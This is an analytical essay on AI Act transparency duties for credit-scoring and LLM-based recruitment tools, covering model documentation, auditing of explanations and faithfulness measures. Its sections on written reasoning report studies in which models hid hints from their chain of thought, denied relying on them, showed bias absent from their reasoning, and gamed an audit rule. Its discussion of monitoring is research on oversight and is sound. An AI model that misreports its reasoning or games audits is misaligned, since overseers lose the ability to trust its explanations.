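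Statistics by group avoid most of this, but they can expose individuals if the group is tiny. A provider might therefore withhold results for any group of fewer than 50 people. Deployers often can't test these groups either. The provider can still state that its data included fewer than 50 newcomers, which is enough to warn the loan officer and reveals nothing about any of them.

A person who looked at one loan record per second for eight hours a day would need 69 working days to get through two million, and would probably learn very little. A joinery firm would gain nothing from the data behind its recruitment system. Volume is no obstacle for a large bank's statisticians, who would write a program to count the records they were interested in. The American experience with model cards suggests that even a short description goes unread if it reaches the wrong person, which is a reason to address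 it to whoever chooses and configures the system.

The best argument for going beyond descriptions is that the provider writes them, and a bank that doubts a stated count cannot repeat it. One remedy is to let deployers query the data without receiving it. The bank could ask how many past borrowers had lived in the country for less than a year and how many of those defaulted, and the provider would run the count and return two numbers. Under Article 74, a market surveillance authority could later repeat the count on the same records, where its tasks require it and under a duty of confidentiality, so a provider that gave a false answer would risk discovery.

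But the bank can't make the authority examine the training data, and the data may no longer exist by the time the bank has reason to ask. The AI Act obliges providers to keep their technical documentation for ten years but has no express retention rule for the data sets, while the GDPR requires companies to delete personal data that they no longer need. An authority investigating a five-year-old scoring system might find that the only remaining evidence of the training data is the provider's own description.

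## Systems built on general-purpose language models

A company can sell a high-risk system without having had the training data. Suppose the recruitment system that the joinery firm and the large bank both bought sends each application to a general-purpose language model that another company made and runs on its own servers. The recruitment system's provider wrote the prompts, the screens and the ranking rules, but did not train any model. The provider still has to supply everything that Article 13 requires.

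*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, which researchers wrote with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, describes the usual steps in an AI recruitment tool. The software extracts qualifications and experience from a CV, converts the text into numbers that it can compare with the job description, scores the match and draws up a shortlist. A recruiter then makes the final decision. A language model can do most of this in a single step. One of the 488 questions in the paper's checklist for providers is whether they can see the whole computation behind a score, including the parts that run in other companies' components. A provider that uses a closed model cannot see the whole computation.

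### What the model's maker must disclose

According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, Article 53(1)(b) of the AI Act requires a model's maker to give documentation to providers that intend to build the model into their systems. The documentation must give them a "good understanding" of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to comply with their own obligations under the Act. Because the duty extends to providers that only intend to use the model, a provider can ask for the documentation before choosing one, whereas an employer has no such right before it buys the finished tool.

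The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets out the minimum contents, which include the tasks the model is meant for, its acceptable use policy, its architecture and size, the formats and maximum length of its inputs, and information on the type, origin and curation of the training data. No item requires error rates, known weaknesses or differences between groups of people. A maker could therefore complete the list without disclosing anything about how the model treats job applicants. It would still have to provide a good understanding of the model's limitations, but the Act does not define "good", and the duty is subject to the protection of trade secrets.

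Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, makers that sign the transparency chapter commit to documenting the items in a *Model Documentation Form*, which marks who may see each item. The table shows how this applies to the recruitment tool.

| Information about the language model | Provider of the recruitment tool | Authorities | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended or prohibited uses | Yes | On request | If the provider passes it on |
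| Type and origin of the training data | Tick boxes such as "web crawling" and "user data" | On request | In broad terms, from the public summary |
| Languages, regions and subjects the data covers | No | On request | Only if the public summary mentions them |
| Steps taken against bias in the data | No | On request | No |
| Main design choices in training | No | On request | No |
| Accuracy in ranking job applicants | No item | No item | From the provider's own tests |

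So the provider learns that the maker collected text from the web, but not how much of it was in Finnish or came from Europe. A recruitment company selling in Finland would want to know that before relying on the model to read Finnish CVs.

The provider can ask the model's maker for more information. The Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter* page reproduces signatories' commitment to supply additional information that a provider needs to understand the model or comply with the Act, normally within 14 days. Trade secrets limit this commitment too. A precise request, such as for test results on Finnish text, is probably harder to refuse than a request for "all information on bias". If the maker refuses, the provider can complain to the Commission, which opened a channel for such complaints on 31 July 2026. The channel is for companies that build systems on general-purpose models,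 so an employer that only uses the recruitment tool can't complain there about the model's documentation.

These duties already apply, unlike those in Article 13, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent model makers its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

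A maker that publishes a model's parameters, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence owes the provider no documentation under Article 53(1)(b), unless the model is powerful enough for the Act to class it as posing systemic risk. The provider can then run the model on its own machines and examine its inner workings, but may have to find out the model's limitations for itself.

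### The public summary of training content

The only document about the training data that the employer can read without anyone's help is a public summary, which Article 53(1)(d) requires even for openly licensed models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the summary's purpose as making the data more transparent and helping people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, to exercise their rights. The template for the summary therefore covers which large public datasets the maker used, which websites it crawled, and whether it used customers' data or text generated by other models. A novelist can use this information to look for her books, but the template doesn't cover what an employer wants to know, such as whether the model ranks older welders fairly.

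Developers were also slow to publish summaries of their models' training content. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They graded five documents, from Microsoft and other developers, against 242 criteria. Microsoft's document was not labelled a public summary, and its answer to a question about data sources was that Microsoft follows all relevant laws on personal information.

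Disclosure has improved since enforcement began. By early December the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page, which continues this work, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that appeared to lack one. Its grades for the best-known models are mediocre. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, while Apertus, an open Swiss model, got an A and an A+. The grades depend on how the researchers weight the criteria, and a maker with simple data has less to disclose, but some gaps are clear. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the lab reported that no maker had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template asks for them.

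A summary can occasionally help an employer. The one for Bielik, a Polish model, notes in an optional field that the data focused on Polish and EU legal and administrative texts and included Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian. This is relevant to a Polish town hall considering a recruitment tool built on Bielik, but it doesn't show how accurately the tool ranks applicants.

### Contracts along the chain

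Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25* page shows the original wording, which covered suppliers of "an AI system, tools, services, components, or processes". The European Commission's *Article 25* page shows that the 2026 amendment added "AI model", so model makers can no longer argue that the list leaves them out.

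But the recruitment company may have no contract with the maker. Many companies rent access to models from a cloud service, which has its own contract with the maker. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, compares two ways to handle this. The provider could make a separate agreement with every supplier, as Article 25(4) seems to envisage, or each company could get information from its own supplier and pass it on. He prefers the second because a provider can't contract with companies it doesn't know about. He concedes that Article 25(4) barely covers what suppliers owe one another further up the chain.

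Schnurr also proposes that the duty should arise only where the supplier has a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system, and that suppliers should be able to rule out high-risk uses in their terms. This would exempt a company whose search engine a recruitment tool happens to use. A model maker whose models reach recruitment companies only through a cloud service would also owe those companies nothing under Article 25(4). The proposal protects suppliers well, but it leaves the provider dependent on what the cloud service has persuaded the model maker to disclose. Apple and Microsoft are among the companies that supported the series in which Schnurr's paper appeared, though he wrote it in a personal capacity.

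Article 25(4) exempts free and open-source tools from the requirement for a written agreement, but not openly licensed general-purpose models. A provider that downloads such a model therefore seems to need a written agreement with its maker, whom it may never have contacted. The AI Office may publish template contract terms, which could solve this, but according to *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, it had not yet done so.

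An employer can also become a provider by using a general chatbot for recruitment. Suppose the office manager of the 30-person joinery firm cancels the recruitment system, pastes 60 CVs into a chatbot and asks it to rank them. Under Article 25(1), a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider. The firm would then probably have to produce instructions for its own use of the system and carry out a conformity assessment. The chatbot's maker would have to help by supplying technical documentation, known failure modes and access for testing. But this duty would not apply if the maker had clearly specified, for example in its terms of use, that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. The firm could therefore have a provider's obligations without a right to assistance.

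Even if every company cooperates, the employer receives only what the recruitment company puts in the instructions for use. The employer has no right of its own to the model's documentation, and the recruitment company may have agreed to keep it confidential in order to obtain it.

### Whether the model's written reasoning explains its score

Unlike a credit-scoring formula, a language model can produce an explanation in ordinary sentences. Many models write a *chain of thought*, a passage of reasoning before the answer. For a job applicant with a score of 62 out of 100, the passage might include eight years of joinery experience, no certificate for the firm's cutting machines and a two-year gap in employment. A recruiter can read this in seconds, but its value as an explanation depends on its faithfulness, or how accurately it describes what the model did.

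A language model produces text one piece at a time, and everything it has already written becomes part of the input for the next piece. Reasoning written before a score can therefore affect the score. But the model also does a lot of internal computation at every step, and the text does not necessarily reflect all of it.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave two models multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a particular answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, the hint appeared in the reasoning in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Claude's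 reasoning was longer on average when it left out the hint, and often included other arguments for the hinted answer. Training the model to solve hard problems at first increased how often its reasoning included the hint, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder one.

Other tests give very different figures for the same model. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues used no hints. They asked models pairs of questions, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether B is longer than A, and looked for models that systematically answered "yes" to both or "no" to both, with a plausible argument each time. They found this in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on. So a provider can't quote a single "faithfulness rate" for a model, because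 the rate depends on what the model might be leaving out.

Task difficulty also matters. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated the hint experiment in August 2025 with hints that took several steps to decode. The models nearly always wrote out the decoding, since they could hardly use the hint without doing so. *Monitoring Monitorability*, which OpenAI published in December 2025, tested newer models and measured how well a reader could detect specific properties of their behaviour from their reasoning. Detection worked fairly well for most of the models, though not perfectly, and was easier when the reasoning was longer. These results are encouraging for people who want to catch a model planning something complicated.

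Written reasoning is less useful as a check in recruitment, because a model can prefer a certain kind of name or university without writing out any steps. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks tested a very similar case in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). They asked commercial and open models whether to interview applicants whose CVs differed only in signs of race and gender. With simple prompts that told the models not to discriminate, the differences were small. When the prompts included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of applicants, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black over white applicants and women over men. Karvonen and Marks reported separately that the models' written reasoning showed no sign of this bias, so a recruiter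 could not have detected it by reading that reasoning.

Asking the model afterwards what influenced its answer is no more reliable. In *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning* (2026), William Walden extended the hint experiment by telling models to look out for unusual content in the prompt and asking whether they had relied on it. The models often denied using hints that had demonstrably changed their answers.

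The models in the 2025 experiments are no longer the strongest on the market, and newer ones might do better or worse. A provider that wants to present the reasoning as an explanation should therefore run a similar test on the model and prompts it uses. It also needs access to the full reasoning text. When OpenAI launched its first reasoning model in 2024, it showed users only a summary, which can omit things the original text mentioned.

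### Explanations from inside the model

Researchers can also bypass the model's text and study its internal computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this for single outputs of Claude 3.5 Haiku:

1. They trained a second network to imitate parts of the model using *features*, components that each respond to something a person can recognise, such as "Texas" or "a capital city".
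2. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of the features that had contributed to the answer and how they influenced one another.
3. They suppressed or replaced a feature in the original model and checked whether the answer changed as the graph predicted.

When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". Changing the computation and observing the effect gives much stronger evidence of how the model reached its answer than a sentence in which the model mentions Texas.

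The same method showed that the model's explanation of its own arithmetic was false. To add 36 and 59, the model used one path to estimate the rough size of the sum and another to work out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as people learn to do at school. Nothing suggests that it was hiding anything, as it had learned to do arithmetic and to describe arithmetic from different evidence.

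This method takes too much specialist time for everyday recruitment. Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for prompts of a few dozen words, an expert needed several hours to understand the graph, and a CV with a job description can run to 1,500 words. If each of the joinery firm's 60 applications took only three hours, a round of hiring would require 180 hours of specialist work. Anthropic has since released tools that draw such graphs automatically for some open models, but somebody still has to interpret them.

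The method also needs access to the model's parameters, which the maker of a closed model does not give to the recruitment company, let alone to the employer. A company that builds on an open model could use the method to investigate a few suspicious scores or a recurring fault.

Research on internals is more practical for correcting a tool in general. Karvonen and Marks found the directions in several open models' internal signals that corresponded to race and gender, and neutralised them while the models ran. This reduced the differences in interview rates to below 2.5 percentage points in every case, and usually below 1. The method does not explain any individual's score, but a provider could do it once, measure the result and report it in the instructions for use.

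### What the recruitment tool can rely on

Running an altered application, as the loan officer could with the missed payment, also works for a language model. To check whether the two-year employment gap lowered the applicant's score, the recruiter should run the CV several times with the gap and several times without it, because language models can give different answers to the same input. Ten runs of the original CV might give scores between 58 and 66, with an average of 62, and ten runs without the gap might give scores between 67 and 75, with an average of 71. The gap would then have lowered the score by about nine points. A single run of each version could have shown a difference of anything from 1 to 17 points. The result doesn't depend on what the model writes about itself, but deleting a line from a CV can make the rest read oddly, which may also affect the score.

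The same technique can test for discrimination on a larger scale. Suppose the provider takes 1,000 applications and scores each under a woman's name and a man's. If 135 reach the shortlist only under the woman's name and 15 only under the man's, the difference in shortlisting rates is 12 percentage points. The margin of error is:

$$\frac{1.96}{1{,}000}\sqrt{135 + 15 - \frac{(135-15)^2}{1{,}000}} \approx 0.023$$

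So the true difference is very likely between about 10 and 14 points. The joinery firm receives too few applications to run such a test, but the provider can run it without having seen any training data and report the result under Article 13(3)(b)(v) as performance for particular groups.

Accuracy tests are harder because somebody has to judge which applicants were suitable. If the provider tests the tool on CVs and expert ratings that it found online, the model may have been trained on the same material, and neither the documentation nor the public summary is detailed enough to rule that out. The provider can largely avoid this problem by using recent applications that nobody has published. Test results also apply only to the version of the model that the provider tested. If the model's maker replaces that version, the error rates in the instructions may become wrong even if the provider's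 own code stays the same, so the contract should guarantee either a fixed version or enough notice to repeat the tests.

With such tests, the tool can probably meet Article 13 even though nobody in the supply chain can fully explain a score. A recruiter can use the documented performance to interpret the scores, and repeated runs can supply a reason when the recruiter needs one to oversee a particular case. A provider that offers only the model's chain of thought would have a much weaker claim to compliance, because the recruiter would have no error rates and the stated reasons may not be the real ones.

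The chain of thought is still worth showing if the provider describes it accurately, because it gives the recruiter points to check. If it mentions a missing certificate, the recruiter can look for the certificate in the CV, which may reveal a reading error. But a provider that calls this text "the reasons for the score" in its instructions, without having tested whether it is, makes a claim it can't support. The employer would repeat that claim if it copied the text into its answer to a rejected applicant.

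A provider can't use missing information about the model as an excuse for having no tests of its own, because Article 13 makes no exception for components from other companies. If a provider can't find out how a model performs on applications in Finnish, it can exclude those applications from the intended purpose or build on a different model.

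## Why it is hard to verify that an explanation is true

Suppose the credit-scoring system does give reasons. Beside the 17% score, the loan officer reads that the applicant's missed payment was the main reason for it. The officer might read exactly the same sentence if the system had relied mainly on her age. There is an argument that nobody outside the provider can tell these two cases apart:

1. To verify an explanation, someone must compare it with what the model did.
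2. There is usually no independent record of the model's reasons.
3. Outsiders see only inputs, outputs and the explanations they receive.
4. Many different explanations fit the same inputs and outputs.
5. Outsiders therefore cannot tell a true explanation from a merely plausible one.

### How far the argument holds

Checking an explanation against the model requires knowing what the explanation claims. "The score would have been 8% without the missed payment" is precise, and running the model once on the application with the missed payment removed shows whether it is true. "The missed payment was the main reason" is vaguer, because it could mean that no other correction would have lowered the score as much, or that the missed payment would have produced a high score by itself. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*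 that a list of important inputs does not make clear which of these it means.

A provider can record every step of a model's calculation, but those steps are not reasons for the output. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that a complicated model generally has no unique true reason for an output. On German credit data, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. Each described a change that would have reversed the decision, so even a complete record of the calculation would not have shown which one to give.

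How much outsiders can see of an AI system varies. An applicant knows only one application and one result. A bank sees thousands of scores and may be able to run altered applications through the system. A market surveillance authority can sometimes obtain the source code.

Different models can produce similar explanations. Bordt and colleagues trained a classifier on breast cancer data, and it reached 96% accuracy. They then trained the same classifier on random diagnoses. The two models' SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart, so a reader could not have used them to determine whether the model had learned anything about cancer.

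The conclusion therefore holds for someone who has a single explanation and no way to test it, but it is too strong for a bank that can run tests, because tests can show whether precise claims are true and expose some false ones.

### A single explanation from a remote service

*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares a remote AI service to a nightclub bouncer who turns a guest away and blames her white shoes. The guest can see that her shoes are white, but she cannot check whether he turns away everyone in white shoes, so she does not know whether her skin colour was the real reason.

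The proof assumes that the service always gives an explanation and that the explanation always matches the user's data and the decision. Even under these generous assumptions, for any single decision there is a rule that ignores all forbidden characteristics and gives the same result. An explanation that describes this rule passes every check the user can make, whether or not the service uses that rule.

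Any one yes-or-no decision is consistent with half of all possible rules that ignore forbidden characteristics. If an application consists of 20 yes-or-no facts, there are about a million possible applications and $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ possible rules. Ten decisions on different applications eliminate all but one in 1,024 of the rules, which still leaves $2^{1{,}048{,}566}$.

Sending a model more requests can reveal a contradiction in its explanations. If a bouncer turns away one guest for wearing white shoes but admits another who is wearing them, the shoes were not the whole reason. Similarly, if two applicants are identical in every permitted characteristic but get different decisions, the model must use a forbidden one. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that such a pair exists for every model that uses a forbidden characteristic, but in the worst case, finding it requires trying every possible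 input.

Researchers tested how hard it is to verify an explanation in practice, using 30 small neural networks that predicted credit risk from German data. Changing an applicant's employment, age, sex and marital status, and status as a foreigner together altered the decision in 4.25% of tests on average. Changing only sex and marital status altered it in 0.27%. They report that a tester who wanted 99% confidence would need 160 pairs of applications in the first case and 2,555 in the second.

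A bank could easily automate that many tests if its contract allowed them, but an applicant could not, and the service could block anyone who sent too many requests. Tests that find no contradiction don't prove that there is none. And even if the model ignores sex entirely, it may have scored this applicant mainly on her debts when the explanation attributes her score to her missed payment.

### How many cases an auditor needs

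Applicants could instead pool their decisions and explanations, perhaps through a consumer organisation. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculate how many cases such an auditor would need. They treat an explanation as a simple rule $g$ that should match the model $f$ within a region $R$ around the applicant. For example, among people with similar incomes and debts, the system might refuse everyone with a missed payment. The explanation's error is the share of people in the region for whom the rule gives the wrong answer:

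$$L = \Pr\bigl(g(x') \neq f(x') \mid x' \in R\bigr)$$

The auditor wants to know how many of the provider's explanations have an error above some limit. To estimate the error of one explanation, the auditor needs other applicants from the same region. If the region contains 1% of all applicants, 5,000 random cases will include about 50 of them, but if it contains one applicant in 100,000, the auditor needs five million cases to find that many.

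Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that an auditor cannot generally avoid this problem with a cleverer analysis of the cases. For any auditing method, there is a model and a set of explanations that will mislead it at least a third of the time unless the number of cases is roughly proportional to $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the share of people in the smallest region. They also give a method that works with a number of cases proportional to $1/\lambda$.

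The region that an explanation covers can become tiny when a model has many inputs. In one constructed example, the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model gives points on the middle sphere the opposite decision from the rest. For a point on the outer sphere, a straight-line rule either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data, where $d$ is the number of inputs.

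| Inputs | Largest share a reasonably accurate explanation can cover | Random cases needed to find about 50 in the region |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 81 | 4,050 |
| 10 | 1 in 19,683 | About 984,000 |
| 20 | 1 in 1.16 billion | About 58 billion |

Real loan data may not behave like these spheres. The general lower bound is a worst case, and it assumes that at least one input, such as an exact income, practically never takes the same value twice. The bound doesn't cover SHAP, which doesn't define a region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think auditors can check rule-based explanations when the data has few columns.

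Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also assume that the auditor cannot choose which cases it sees. A bank that can run altered applications could immediately create 50 inside the region, provided that the explanation states where the region ends. Some of these might combine facts that no real applicant has. The result is therefore most discouraging for applicants and the groups that represent them. The researchers conclude that only an auditor with more access to the AI model could solve the problem.

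An auditor who can run tests still has to decide which reasons to test. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, studied language models that report how much each part of an input influenced their answer. An auditor replaces one part several times, observes how often the answer changes, and penalises the squared difference between that frequency and the reported influence. When the auditor's budget is limited, testing mainly the parts that the model reported as important seems natural.

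This makes honesty costly. Suppose a fact changes the answer half the time, and the auditor tries three replacements. The observed rate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so an honest report of 1/2 never matches it exactly, and the average penalty is:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{3} \approx 0.083$$

A model that reports that no factor affected its output faces no checks and no penalty. When Zhang and colleagues told five commercial language models about the payoffs, the models almost always chose whichever report the audit rule rewarded. A bonus for each reported factor that the auditor checks creates the opposite problem, because it rewards naming irrelevant factors. Zhang and colleagues recommend reserving some checks for factors chosen without regard to the report, so that honest reports are rewarded more than empty ones. A supervisor examining the credit-scoring system should likewise test the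 effect of age even if no explanation mentions it.

### Opposed interests

How much checking an explanation needs depends partly on what its author stands to gain. Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings from adversarial ones. In a cooperative setting, such as a company building a skin cancer detector for doctors, both sides want explanations that reveal the system's mistakes. In an adversarial setting, such as a bank refusing a loan, the bank may prefer an explanation that the applicant cannot challenge. Researchers have shown that providers can produce explanations that look sound but mislead.

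Even a bank that says nothing false has considerable freedom in how it explains a decision. The explanation depends on the method, its settings and the comparison data, and often nothing about the model determines which choice is right. Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations cannot achieve the law's aims when the parties' interests conflict.

Bordt and colleagues' argument applies more directly to the explanation a bank owes an applicant than to the provider's duty under Article 13. They treat the developer and the organisation using the system as one party because the two usually have the same interests. The bank loses money if the scores are wrong, so it wants to know about faults, and the provider wants to keep the bank as a customer. They also note that a party has more reason to explain honestly when it expects a long relationship than when it gives a single explanation.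 The provider deals with the bank for years, while an applicant may ask the bank for an explanation only once.

A provider may hesitate to give a bank explanations that expose a defect in its AI system if the bank could then return the system or claim damages. When an applicant the bank has refused sues, both the provider and the bank benefit from an explanation that is hard to dispute.

### Testing the decisions instead

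Bordt and colleagues add that anyone with enough access to test explanations should ignore them and test the decisions directly. An examiner who suspects discrimination can compare the scores of men and women without asking the provider to explain any difference. With full access to the source code and training data, she could also check that the provider had run its explanation method properly, but not that it was the right method.

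This is good advice for examiners, but explanations are still useful. In *XAudit* (2022), they considerably reduced the average number of queries that an auditor needed. But the paper leaves incorrect explanations to future research, so the saving depends on the explanations being honest, which may be what the auditor is trying to check. Explanations also help people who cannot run tests. An applicant to a bank has more reason to rely on the explanation she receives if a supervisor has checked a random sample of the bank's explanations against altered applications.

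Direct testing is also becoming less work for auditors. The method in *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) measures differences in how a language model treats groups of people, using about a tenth of the queries that ordinary sampling needs. The result holds only for the chosen measure and the version of the model tested. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes a protocol in which the model's owner runs most of the evaluations behind a statistical claim and the auditor checks only a few. The protocol could make it easier to verify the error rates in the instructions for use, but not the reason for a particular score.

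### Measures of faithfulness

Researchers have also tried to quantify faithfulness. *Comprehensiveness* measures how far the output falls after removing the inputs named in the explanation, and *sufficiency* measures how much of the output remains after removing all the other inputs. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

In an example from their paper, a refused credit applicant has four problems on her record. A short credit history and heavy use of her credit limits add 4 to the logarithm of her odds of default, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5, whatever else is on the record.

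| Problem | Share under a version of SHAP | Fall if only this is corrected | Rise if this is the only problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Heavy use of credit limits | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Recent enquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

An explanation that names heavy credit use scores better than one that names late payments if the test is to correct the named problem, but worse if the test is to leave it as the only problem. All the figures are correct, but they measure different things, which is why Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of the explanation should determine the choice of measure.

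The SHAP column comes from a procedure that researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed for telling applicants why they were refused. A notice with room for two reasons would list late payments and enquiries. If the entry for credit use were wrong, correcting it would help the applicant most, but the notice would give her no reason to check it.

Always measuring the effect of a single correction would not solve the problem. If either of two faults is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting one changes nothing, so the measure gives no weight to either. For the loan officer dealing with the wrongly recorded payment, though, the effect of a single correction is clearly the right measure.

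Faithfulness measures have practical weaknesses too. Sarpong and Commey describe tests in which several popular measures correlated only weakly with each other, and they advise using more than one and reporting where they disagree. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), an absurdly wrong explanation of image classifications scored better than leading methods on existing measures. One cause is that the measures rely on altered images, which may look unlike anything in the training data. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) says that some measures mainly score explanations on how closely they resemble the measure's own calculation.

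When researchers have no true explanation to compare against, they can create a case in which they know the answer. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) edits language models so that one of two explanations is known to be faithful, then counts how often each measure of faithfulness scores that explanation higher. This can identify bad measures, but a measure that does well on edited models may still fail on a commercial scoring system, where the true explanation isn't known.

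### Models that contain their own record

The lack of ground truth is a much weaker objection when people can read the model. If the provider publishes its scoring formula, the bank can recalculate the applicant's 17% score. If the formula also reproduces the system's scores for the next thousand applicants, the bank has strong evidence that the system uses it. The bank can then check any statement about the score by arithmetic. For example, the formula does not contain age, so age did not enter the calculation, although the number of years with an employer may partly stand in for it.

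Bordt and colleagues expect much of their criticism not to apply to readable models, but say that research still has to confirm this. But simplicity helps outsiders only if they know about it. If a provider keeps its formula secret, the bank has to rely on the provider's word for how simple it is.

### Cryptographic proofs

A provider can prove some things about a model while keeping the model secret. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) illustrates the idea with software that decides eligibility for a benefit. A citizen could prove that she qualifies without disclosing her income.

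Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, apply this technique to explanations:

1. The provider publishes a *commitment*, a string computed from the model's parameters. It does not reveal the parameters, but it prevents the provider from substituting others later.
2. For each applicant, the provider and the recipient both contribute a random number. Together these determine a sample of similar, made-up applications, so the provider cannot choose a convenient sample.
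3. The provider runs the model on the sample and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, using a method called LIME. The largest weights are the explanation.
4. The provider generates a proof that it followed these steps with the committed model, and the recipient's computer checks it.

LIME finds the weights $w$ by minimising:

$$\sum_i \pi_i\bigl(f(z_i) - w^{\top}z_i\bigr)^2 + \|w\|_1$$

Here $z_i$ is a made-up application, $f(z_i)$ is the model's output for it, and $\pi_i$ is a number that gives more influence to made-up applications close to the real one. The last term keeps the explanation short by pushing unimportant weights towards zero. Repeating the search for the best weights would take longer, so the proof only shows that the provider's weights are close to the best possible.

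Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three standard datasets, two of them about credit. With 300 made-up applications per explanation, generating a proof for a neural network took at most about a minute and a half on a large server, and checking it took about 0.12 seconds. At that speed, the server would need 250 hours to generate proofs for 10,000 applicants one at a time. The networks had only two layers of 16 units, and the random forests had five or six trees, so these times are a poor guide to how long proofs would take for a large commercial model.

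A valid proof shows that the provider used the committed model for both the score and the explanation, and that it followed the stated method. This addresses the suspicion that the provider made the explanation up. It doesn't show that LIME's weighted sum describes the model well near this applicant, or that the loan officer will understand it. It also doesn't show whether the model is corrupt. Yadav and colleagues say that would require a further proof about how the provider trained it. The proof also takes the applicant's data as given, so it would still be valid if that data contained another bank's mistake.

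## What assessors check, and whether testing users would work better

Before a bank can buy a new credit-scoring system in 2028, someone, usually the provider, has to decide that loan officers will be able to interpret its scores. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) describes two assessment routes, internal control by the provider under Annex VI and assessment by a notified body under Annex VII. Article 43 requires the internal route for nearly all Annex III uses, including credit scoring and recruitment. Providers of biometric systems, such as facial recognition, can choose the internal route only if they have applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications. AI in regulated products, such as surgical robots, goes through the assessment that the product legislation already requires.

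Under Annex VI, the provider has to do three things:

1. Check that its quality management system complies with Article 17.
2. Examine its technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the Act's requirements, including Article 13.
3. Check that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation.

The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. No outsider has to read the file before that. A market surveillance authority can demand the file later, along with the data and sometimes the code, but users' misunderstandings are unlikely to prompt an investigation. A loan officer who reads a 20% risk of default as a prediction of default doesn't know she has misread it, so she won't report the mistake.

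A file is good evidence of compliance with part of Article 13. Anyone who reads it can confirm that the instructions for use exist, state an error rate and list the input data, and can compare the stated error rate with the test reports. But Article 13 also requires that deployers be able to understand the instructions and interpret the output, and the file doesn't show whether they can. For example, a loan officer could misread the weight of 0.8 in the published scoring formula, even though the formula was complete and correct.

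The Act allows for better evidence. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to include an assessment of the technical measures that deployers need to interpret the output. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems before sale, against metrics chosen in advance, to ensure that the systems comply with that section of the Act, which includes Article 13. Neither provision mentions tests with users, and a provider could argue that Article 9 concerns only the system's technical performance, but it would then have to explain how else it established that loan officers can interpret a score.

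### The missing standard on transparency

A harmonised standard could settle what evidence is enough, because a provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, according to the European Parliament's timeline, for standards in several areas, including transparency and information for users. The bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025.

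The only standard to emerge so far, EN 18286, covers quality management systems for AI providers. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication, and according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, it became applicable on 14 October 2026 after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. EVS, the Estonian standards body, links it especially to Article 17. A provider that follows the standard can presume that its procedures comply, but not that anyone can interpret its system's scores.

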